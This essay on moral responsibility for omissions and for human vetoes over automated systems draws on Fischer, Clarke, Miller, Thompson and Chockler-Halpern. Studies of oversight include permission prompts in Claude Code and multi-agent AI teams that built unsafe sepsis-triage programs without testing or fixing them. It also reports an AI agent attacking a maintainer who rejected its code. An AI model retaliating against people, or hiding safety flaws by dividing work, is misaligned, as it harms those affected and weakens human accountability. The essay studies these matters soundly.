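Sometimes pressing the button would have made no difference. In a case from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a man called John sees a child struggling in the sea. He thinks he could easily save the child but can't be bothered, and the child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him on the way. Fischer (1997) argues in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* that John may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

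Fischer rejects the obvious explanation, that John could not have saved the child, because of a variation by Harry Frankfurt in which there are no sharks. If John had started to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have overcome him. He never considers it, so the desire never arises. He still could not have saved the child, yet he does seem responsible for not doing so.

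Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask how the omission actually came about. On their account, people are responsible for an omission only if they had what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control over it. This requires that the failure to move come from the person's own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. The outcome must also depend on how the person moves, leaving aside outside interventions that never took place. John has guidance control in Frankfurt's version because the irresistible desire never arose, but he lacks it in the original because the sharks were in the water all along.

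Suppose the grid controller gives two seconds' notice, but the stop button takes five seconds to work. An operator who doesn't know this sees a notice and decides not to bother pressing the button. Like John, this operator may be responsible for not trying, but not for the patient's death. The same would be true if a loose cable kept the button from working. Fischer also discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger, who is more like the operator than John is because the ranger has a duty to act. The ranger should start a backfire to stop a forest fire but is too lazy to try. Unknown to the ranger, the truck's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. The ranger neglected a duty but isn't responsible for failing to stop the fire.

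Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, agrees about the sharks but thinks the account gives the wrong answer when somebody else would have stepped in. Suppose a bad man keeps the sharks in a pen and will release them if anyone attempts a rescue. Because the man never actually releases them, Fischer and Ravizza disregard what he would have done and hold John responsible for not saving the child. Clarke replies that it cannot matter whether the sharks were already loose or would have got out in time. His own test is, roughly, whether the person would have been able to do the thing if they had intended to.

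A shift manager who would have overruled any stop is the control-room equivalent of the bad man. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an operator who doesn't press stop is responsible for the death, because the manager never had to intervene. On Clarke's account, the operator is not responsible, which seems right, since the manager would have kept a stop from taking effect.

Clarke makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability to act. If someone released sharks into the water yesterday so that nobody could save a drowning child, that person may be responsible for not saving one today. Similarly, an operator who unplugged the stop button may be responsible for not stopping the machine.

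If an operator had too little time to press stop, responsibility may lie with the people who set the time limit. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a self-driving car that asks a woman to take over when a child runs into the road. The car gives her too little time to react and injures the child. Porter traces responsibility to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate the driving, including the designers, those who approved the car, and the person who hands the driving over to it. Whether they are also to blame depends partly on whether they were negligent and whether the car's purpose justified the risk. A manager who allowed an operator two seconds to press a stop button, when doing so takes five, would be plainly negligent.

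A window can also be long enough to press the button but too short to judge the notice. The Sharks case doesn't help the operator here, because pressing stop would have saved the patient. But the mistaken notice looked like the 199 sound ones, and pressing stop on every notice there was no time to check would disable the controller and risk a regional blackout. The operator's excuse is ignorance, which works only if the operator is not to blame for being ignorant.

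### Blame for not noticing

Suppose instead that 60 seconds was enough and the gauge worked, but the operator was writing up the shift report and never saw the notice. In *Agency without Action*, Bonicalzi and De Caro (2022) separate clear-eyed omissions from unwitting ones like this. Recent research has mostly been about unwitting omissions, which are puzzling because the person seems to lack both awareness and control. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* mentions people who leave a dog trapped in a car on a hot day. According to common sense, some of them are still to blame.

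One explanation is that the blame comes from an earlier choice, as it does for the driver who knew he had epilepsy. Philosophers call this tracing (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*). Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, gives the example of a clinician who decides to skip the final check of a patient's blood type, although she knows she should do it, and then unknowingly transfuses the wrong blood. An operator who silenced the alarm at the start of the shift to get some peace would likewise be to blame under tracing.

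The main objection to tracing is that people seldom make the kind of earlier choice it requires. On the strict version, the clinician must have known both that skipping the check was wrong and that it might leave her ignorant of something later. Most operators who miss a notice made no such choice. They turned to the shift report because it was due, and there was nothing wrong with coming to work that evening. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy accept that people are therefore to blame much less often than we tend to think. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) defend tracing in *The Truth about Tracing*, and on their version the later outcome only needs to have been reasonably foreseeable. Clarke answers that loosening this requirement does not help much, because there must still be an earlier choice that the person knew to be wrong.

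Clarke thinks a person can be to blame just for falling short of a reasonable standard. His example is Ann, a sober driver who is not speeding. She is thinking about a problem at work when she runs a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. No earlier wrong choice led to this. But she was able to pay attention and to stop, and one could reasonably expect her to notice the sign, so Clarke thinks she is to blame. What is reasonable depends on the person and the circumstances. Ann would have an excuse if she had just had a stroke, if a shrub had hidden the sign, or if a meteorite had exploded in front of her.

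Critics object that this blames people who meant no harm and never knowingly did anything wrong. If blame is a response to ill will or indifference, Ann doesn't deserve it, because she showed neither. Clarke concedes that resentment might not be fitting but thinks anger can be, because Ann could have acted with concern for others and didn't. Benchimol argues instead that a lapse like the lifeguard's can reflect how the person weighs the reasons for acting. That may be true of some lifeguards, but it is risky to infer it from one lapse, since people who care a great deal also forget things. Fernando Rudy also rejects the search for an earlier choice, and argues that people can directly control their own ignorance.

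For operators, the reasonable standard seems the better test, because they agreed to watch. We can blame a lifeguard for not looking at the water without finding an earlier bad choice. But a conscientious person must be able to meet the standard. Staying alert for the one notice in 200 that is mistaken may be much harder than finding time to read them all, even if forty notices take only 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If most well-trained operators would have missed the mistaken notice, missing it isn't much of a fault.

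### Three kinds of on-the-loop weapon

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) sorts on-the-loop weapons by what their human supervisors can achieve with an override. In each kind, the machine picks targets within limits people set beforehand.

With some weapons, the people involved have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgement about every target. Responsibility for an attack can then fall on the operator, the commander and the analyst who reviews the targets.

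In a mass attack, only a machine can pick out and hit so many targets in time. Miller's example is a warship's anti-aircraft system facing a squadron of piloted aircraft, with no civilians in the area. The operator can call off the whole engagement before or after it starts, but isn't expected to judge each aircraft separately. Operators are responsible if they fail to override when they should, or override when the procedures forbid it. The commanders who chose to deploy the weapon are responsible for the results, which might include shooting down an ally's planes.

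The hardest cases involve a single attacker, such as a suicide bomber about to set off a massive bomb in a city, with civilians close by. Someone could physically press the override but has no time to make a considered judgement, even though the danger to civilians calls for one. Miller assigns responsibility in such cases to the commanders who decided to deploy and use the weapon.

Miller's text sometimes calls the mass-attack and single-attacker cases "in-the-loop", but its definitions show that they are on-the-loop. Miller applies the scheme only to weapons, but similar cases could arise on a power grid.

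| What the override allows | Who is responsible, according to Miller | A similar case on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| A considered judgement on each target | Operator, analyst and commander | A 60-second notice, with a gauge to check it against |
| Calling off the whole engagement | Operator, for misusing or not using the override; commanders, for deploying the weapon | A storm in which the controller makes hundreds of cuts and the operator can only switch it off |
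| Pressing a button without time to judge | Commanders | A five-second notice of a cut that may prevent a regional blackout |

Miller is right to hold the commanders responsible in the single-attacker case, since the operator can press the stop button but cannot know whether to. An operator can probably still bear some responsibility, though. One who happened to recognise the supposed bomber as a delivery driver would need no more time to judge, and would be to blame for not pressing the button.

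A system can also change from one kind to another during a shift. On a cold evening, ten notices might arrive in the same minute, which leaves six seconds for each. An operator who could judge every cut that afternoon can no longer do so, although the button and the rules are the same. An investigator would need to know how many other notices were on the screen before deciding what the operator can answer for.

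## How well people can use a veto

An operator who missed the mistaken notice is at fault only if a conscientious person would probably have caught it. Experiments can partly answer whether such a person would have. Researchers who study how people work with machines describe four ways supervisors fail. Their attention fades during a long watch for something rare (vigilance loss). They accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it (automation bias). They lose track of what is happening and what will happen next (loss of situation awareness). After many needless alerts, they stop taking alerts seriously (alarm fatigue). The grid operator, who gets 40 notices a shift, nearly all of them sound, is at risk of all four.

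### After fifty prompts

The largest recent test involved Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer and can ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

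Vigilance loss and alarm fatigue would both produce this fall. The experiment can't separate them, because testers who had seen more prompts had usually been working longer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures also compare different people rather than the same people as they tired.

Ordinary use of the program offers stronger evidence of alarm fatigue. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. But 62 percent of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about system commands. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where redundant warnings make medical staff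 less responsive to critical ones.

Anthropic was defending its decision to replace the prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may look harder when they have something to lose. But even a distracted tester had to click before the command could run, whereas a cut goes ahead if a distracted grid operator does nothing. Operators with a veto would therefore probably catch even less under the same conditions.

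### The missile experiment

Sharkey rejects short veto windows largely because of automation bias, and relies on work by the engineer Mary Cummings. According to Sharkey, people who had to approve a computer's choice of missile target became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. The US Navy wanted this ability, which would require someone to choose which missile to send to a new target. Sixty-four students made that choice using a printed table of missiles and targets, once with the table alone and once with icons that ranked the three possible missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had intelligence that the computer's formula did not include.

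The icons made the students much faster but had no significant overall effect on how often the students chose correctly. However, students with a wrong ranking did worse than students with a right one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2 times in 100.

This result is weaker support than Sharkey needs. The students picked from a ranked list, which is Sharkey's level 2, rather than approving a single choice (level 3) or having a veto (level 4). The students with wrong rankings also had extra intelligence to take into account, so their task may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain say the result does not establish cause and effect. Sharkey also mentions the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. They had ten seconds to veto, but according to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*,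 they also had confusing displays and poor training, so it is hard to tell how much the short window contributed.

Better evidence for automation bias comes from an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings also reports. Forty people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task, and 39 of them followed incorrect computer instructions that they could have checked. Training does not remove the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy study that compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

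Skitka's group later found that people made fewer such errors in a flight simulator when they had to justify their strategies and results. So a utility has a reason to ask operators to explain their decisions, whether or not they would deserve blame after an accident.

### Consent and exception

Drone researchers call it management by consent when the computer waits for approval, and management by exception when it acts unless stopped. Comparisons have not shown that either is clearly better. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, summarises two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which one person supervised up to four simulated drones. Management by consent had significant advantages over manual control. It also gave the best performance and situation awareness in the first study, but the second study found no difference.

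In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with one of four levels of help from the computer. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, but up to 30 seconds beforehand it displayed a box that let the operator veto the action. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could destroy the wrong target.

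Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Operators with the veto scored highest on questions about understanding, probably because they had less to do, but the difference between levels of automation was only marginally significant. They were no better than the others at foreseeing events. They also destroyed more wrong targets than operators at the two middle levels, which Cummings and Mitchell take as a sign of automation bias.

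That interpretation is doubtful. The difference was not statistically significant, and a significant result was very unlikely with only three people at each level. Operators at the lowest level, who got the least help from the computer, also destroyed more wrong targets than the middle groups, although they had no automatic firing to trust too much. Workload had a clearer effect. Operators destroyed eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, seven of them during sessions with many unexpected events. The experiment also does not really compare consent with exception, because no level had the computer propose an action and carry it out once the operator approved.

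There is little direct evidence that attentive people use a veto less well than they use an approval. For the grid, there is better evidence for worrying about ten notices arriving in the same minute.

### Looking without noticing

People may also relax because a machine has already done the work. Psychologists use the term social loafing for making less effort in a team than one would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens with robots. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw its red marks on the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 boards, but five defects on the last 80 had none. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and those working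 with the robot found 3.3, so they missed about twice as many.

The images stayed blurred except where a student moved the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked just as much but paid less attention. Loafing may not be the only cause, though. Rare things are easier to miss, and the students with the robot had few unmarked defects to find, while those working alone had 24 defects to find in the same batch.

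The students' lapse hardly showed in their behaviour, and they seem not to have noticed it themselves. An investigator could watch a video of the grid operator reading every notice and still not know whether the operator was checking them. The operator may also sincerely believe they were paying attention when they weren't.

Automation can also change whether people feel they are acting at all. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In one, Berberian and colleagues varied how much an autopilot helped participants avoid a conflict in a flight simulator. The more the autopilot did, the less participants said they had caused the manoeuvre. Other experiments found that assistance can increase the feeling of control. Wen and colleagues had people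 move a dot that responded after a delay, and they felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command.

The pilots' ratings may have been accurate, since the autopilot was doing more. The players' ratings probably weren't, because the players felt more in control when the computer was overriding them. A feeling of control is therefore poor evidence of responsibility, and feeling like a spectator doesn't excuse an operator. Still, the feeling may affect how people work. Pagliari and colleagues cite research linking a weaker sense of agency to less effort and poorer monitoring. Cummings warns that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. If an interface has this effect on most conscientious operators, its designers are partly responsible for the inattention.

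### Why it can be reasonable to stay silent

Suppose the grid operator is fully alert and quite good at the job, objecting to 80 percent of mistaken notices and wrongly objecting to only 5 percent of sound ones. In 200 notices, one of them mistaken, the average results are:

| | Operator objects | Operator stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken notices | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sound notices | 9.95 | 189.05 | 199 |
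| All notices | 10.75 | 189.25 | 200 |

Only 0.8 of the 10.75 vetoes, or about 7 percent, are right. The operator is 16 times as likely to object to a mistaken notice as to a sound one, but sound notices are 199 times as common. Catching every mistaken notice would raise the share of right vetoes only to 9 percent. Reducing objections to sound notices from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it to 45 percent. A gauge that lets operators quickly confirm that a notice is sound would therefore improve the accuracy of vetoes more than telling operators to be vigilant.

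In a year with about 43,800 notices, operators like this one would stop 175 mistaken cuts and block nearly 2,200 necessary ones. Their vetoes are worthwhile only if a mistaken cut is, on average, more than 12 times as bad as blocking a necessary one. That may not be the case if blocking a necessary cut can black out a region.

Suppose that on the evening of the death the operator felt a doubt of this ordinary kind, could not resolve it in 60 seconds, and let the cut go ahead. Unlike the would-be rescuer in the Sharks case, the operator could have prevented the death. But such doubts are wrong 93 times in 100, and acting on all of them might have killed more people. If so, the operator made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and is not to blame for it. The patient's family, who know the notice was mistaken, will naturally think the operator should have given the doubt more weight.

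This defence fails if the gauge showed that the line was nowhere near overloading. That would almost never happen with a sound notice, so the operator should have pressed stop. The defence also fails for an operator who never looked at the gauge, because the reading might have shown whether to press stop. The utility could make silence harder to defend by having the button only delay the cut for two minutes while the operator checked. A wrong veto would then usually do little harm.

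But if the managers want operators to ignore ordinary doubts, they can't also count on the veto to catch most mistaken cuts.

### Measuring an operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. Imagine knowing everything that the machine detected, inferred and selected. If that is enough to predict the outcome with certainty, the person contributes nothing. The more uncertainty remains, the larger the person's share. The formula is:

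Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- **Z** is the action that the whole system carries out, such as cutting the power or leaving it on.
- **Y₁ … Yₘ** are the machine's readings of *m* measurable features of its surroundings, such as the load on each line.
- **Yₐ** is the machine's analysis, a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world.
- **Yₛ** is the action that the machine selects.
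- **H(Z)** is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum covers all outcomes. It is 0 if the outcome is certain, and 1 if two outcomes are equally likely.
- **H(Z | …)** is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows everything after the bar.

The result lies between 0 and 1. In an example about weapons, Douer and Meyer simplify the formula to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification of a target. This version also works for the grid if Y is the controller's choice of whether to cut.

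Suppose that on a busy evening the controller chooses to cut in half of the cases it considers. If the operator never objects, Y completely determines Z, so the score is 0 / 1 = 0. If the operator can order cuts as well as stop them, ignores the controller, and cuts half the time, knowing Y doesn't help predict Z, so the score is 1 / 1 = 1.

The real grid operator can only stop cuts. If this operator judges independently and stops half of them, the outcome is certain when the controller chooses not to cut and has 1 bit of uncertainty when it chooses to cut. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. Power goes off in a quarter of cases, so H(Z) is about 0.81 bits and the score is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.62. The table adds two more operators.

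| Operator | Uncertainty left after knowing Y | H(Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never objects | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Stops every mistaken cut and no others | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Stops 80% of mistaken cuts and 5% of sound ones | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Judges independently, stops half of all cuts | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Judges independently, can also order cuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect operator scores far lower than one who is usually wrong to object, because every departure from the controller's choice, good or bad, raises the score. An operator who pressed stop at random on the same share of notices would also score 0.15. As Douer and Meyer make clear, the measure covers only causal influence, not what the operator knew, could have found out, or had a duty to do. It is also an average over many cases, so it can't determine anyone's share in one death.

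Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way over time, which rules out fatigue. In their weapons example, the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and is under no time pressure. On these assumptions, they find that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can give the same score. This is unsurprising because the two arrangements differ mainly when an operator is absent, slow or undecided, and the operator in their example is never any of these.

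In Douer and Meyer's example, if the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, and both have the same priorities, the person's score falls below 0.2. If the machine is more than three times as good, the score is close to 0. A sensible operator defers to a machine that is better at the task, so a veto gives that operator little influence. Douer and Meyer warn that calling the operator responsible anyway can lead to unjustified liability and self-blame.

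### Approving each step or interrupting

Claude Code's users can approve each action, or let the program run and interrupt it when they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the program), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still supervising, but in a different way.

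That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. But in a separate sample of software agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 percent on highly complex ones.

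Late interruptions are also easier to recover from in software than on a power grid, where a failure can kill people. Users can test code before releasing it, and only 0.8 percent of actions in that sample appeared irreversible, so a programmer who interrupts late can often undo the damage.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. A grid controller could similarly wait for approval when its readings conflicted and act unless stopped when they agreed. The operator would then have fewer notices to doubt. This would not have helped with the fatal notice if the controller had been wrong even though its readings agreed.

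In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automatic check as the default for many Claude Code users. In an experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. They may do that better if they have only a few to review, since users who approve nearly every prompt are much more critical of plans.

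## Many contributors: how blame thins out

If the operator has a good excuse for not stopping the mistaken cut, the patient's family will look for someone else to blame among the people who supplied, tested, bought and managed the controller. They would face what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

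Thompson would rather ask, about each person, whether they helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Thompson rejects two common alternatives, which are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the whole organisation. Blaming the utility's chief executive may punish someone who could not have prevented the death, and blaming the whole utility treats a careless tester the same as a colleague in payroll.

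In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that a popular excuse among officials, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," fails this test. If it excused one of them, it would excuse each of the others, and nobody would be responsible. Suppose the tester who approved the grid controller after too few trials says that any other tester at the firm would have approved it too. Even if that is true, the approval still counts as a cause of the death, because it would have been necessary if nobody else had been ready to approve the controller.

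Thompson also advises describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to say who is responsible for the damage from an oil spill, but easier to say who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well.

Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm from a large disaster can exceed the combined wrongdoing of the individuals involved. He is right, but this mismatch comes partly from luck as well as from the number of contributors. A lone driver who glances at a phone for a second and kills a child has also committed a small fault with a terrible result. The patient's family would face the same mismatch if one person had built and run the whole controller.

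Investigators sometimes decline to look for individuals to blame. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 wrote that its "aim has not been to assign individual blame." One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. So a report that names nobody is only weak evidence that nobody was at fault.

### Six contributors to one mistaken cut

Suppose that six parties each did something wrong before the fatal cut.

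| Contributor | Fault | Whom the contributor can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Left most cold evenings out of the load records | The engineers, who never checked the records for gaps |
| Engineers | Trained the controller on those records | The tester, whose job was to find errors like this one |
| Tester | Ran too few trials in cold weather | The buyer, who saw the list of trials and accepted it |
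| Buyer | Let the controller act unless stopped, without asking how often it was wrong | The shift manager, who had to keep the notices at a rate that operators could check |
| Shift manager | Let the notices climb to 40 a shift | The operator, who had 60 seconds and a working gauge |
| Operator | Only glanced at the notice | The engineers, whose controller made a mistaken notice look like a sound one |

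Everything in the last column is true, and the operator's answer leads back to the engineers, so the family could keep being sent from one party to the next. But pointing to someone else's fault doesn't remove your own. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the same pattern in AI supply chains, where each participant can plausibly redirect blame and poor records make it hard to find where things went wrong.

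Some of the parties may not know about the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a system's user may be unaware of it. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from the way several parts work together and appear only once the system is in use. The last is the hardest on the family, because every part could pass a careful inspection. Work habits add to the problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews with engineers by Widder and Nafus, and suggests that people who build AI from separate modules may take responsibility only for the parts they control directly.

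A human veto makes all of these excuses easier, because everyone upstream can say the operator was there to catch mistakes. The supplier, engineers, tester, buyer and shift manager all rely on the same safeguard, and each may take less care because of it. Suppose the operator stops 80 percent of mistaken cuts, but with the operator there, the engineers make five times as many errors and the tester lets five times as large a share of those errors through. The operator then faces 25 times as many mistaken notices. A fifth of them go ahead, so the district has five times as many mistaken cuts as it would with no veto and more careful colleagues.

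The operator is also the easiest of the six to find. The log records the minute when the operator did not stop the machine, while the buyer's decision may appear only in old meeting notes. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and added three more barriers to accountability, summarised in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026). The first is treating bugs as unavoidable. The grid engineers can truthfully say that all software has errors, but somebody decided that 1 mistaken notice in 200 was good enough to ship. The second is blaming the computer, as when the utility announces that "the system" cut the power. The third is ownership without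 liability. A software company may own the controller and collect the licence fees, while its contract with the utility disclaims responsibility for any harm.

Nissenbaum's main concern was accountability, not liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. The difference matters when there are many contributors, because they will argue over how much compensation each should pay, but an explanation doesn't have to be divided. All six parties in the grid case could give the family a full account of their own part, even if each deserves only a little blame.

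Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. They compiled 20 warning signs from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

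Someone was running the agent in this example, and a rule requiring operators to register would have given the maintainer the operator's name, so the example does not show that blame had thinned out. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can return if people change the arrangement, so "impossible" here means impossible under the existing arrangement.

### Bystanders and AI teams

One operator can miss a mistaken notice, and an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) gives a reason to doubt that showing it to several would solve the problem. Students in separate rooms discussed college life over an intercom with recorded voices that they took for other students. One of the voices then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who believed one other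 person was listening and 31 percent of those who believed four others were.

These figures describe individual students, but a victim needs only one person to help. If two real listeners each independently had a 62 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.38², or 86 percent. With five listeners at 31 percent each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. The victim would therefore be about equally safe with one, two or five listeners. Likewise, a utility that assigned five operators to each notice might pay five salaries and be about as well protected as with one operator. The effect may be weaker in a control room because operators, unlike the students, have a duty to respond, but each operator would also know that the others had the same duty.

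Teams of AI agents can show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the models had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

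The teams' programs were usually more dangerous. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

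To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. Nearly two-thirds of this narrowing came when they added attempts at a fix to the adjustment. Dividing up the work hid the danger, and teams were also less likely to act when an agent had seen it.

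These findings warrant some caution. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that sticks to its own module may just be following instructions. A company might well prefer that to an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited.

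The attempts to close the gap are more useful to a utility. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not work, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one safety lead, an agent assigned to make the whole program safe and allowed to change any part of it. If people behave similarly, a memo telling all six contributors that safety is everyone's job would achieve little, and the utility would do better to give one of them the job of checking the whole controller and the power to send it back.

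### Putting numbers on responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose one measure of how much a person's choice mattered and another that also takes account of what the person believed. Unlike Douer and Meyer's measure of an operator's influence, which averages over many cases, these apply to a single event. The first is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

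A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person's choice. If the choice did not help cause the outcome, the degree is 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one person's vote could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6.

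The second measure is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the person thought possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × r(s)

- **s** is a possible situation, and the sum covers all of them.
- **Pr(s)** is the probability that the person gave to that situation.
- **r(s)** is the person's degree of responsibility if that situation is the real one.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But since none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

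Suppose several grid operators receive the fatal notice and all can see it is mistaken. Any one of them could stop the cut by objecting, yet none does. Each has degree of responsibility 1, because one objection would have been enough. But suppose each expected every colleague to object with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An operator's silence matters only if all the colleagues stay silent too. The chance of that is 0.3 with one colleague and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with two.

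| Operators | Responsibility of each | Total responsibility | Blame of each | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The shares of blame don't have to add up to 1. If the utility adds operators, more people could have prevented the death, but there is less blame in total.

The operators deserve such low scores only if it was reasonable to expect so much of their colleagues. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he should have found out. The operators may have been just as careless in assuming a 0.7 chance that each colleague would intervene. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, only 13.6 percent of testers refused a dangerous command. If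 the operators should have expected no more than that of each other, their blame rises to 0.86 with one colleague and 0.75 with two.

By the same arithmetic, a veto can reduce the blame of people upstream. Suppose the tester's carelessness was certain to let the fault through, and the tester expected the operator to stop 80 percent of mistaken cuts. The tester's degree of blame for this particular cut is then 0.2, when it would have been 1 with no operator. But at 219 mistaken notices a year, the tester could be practically certain that some mistaken cut would get past the operator, so the tester's degree of blame for there being any mistaken cuts is close to 1. Thompson advises describing outcomes carefully, and here the choice of description moves the degree of blame from 0.2 to nearly 1. The second description is fairer because the tester was approving a controller for years of use, not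 for one evening.

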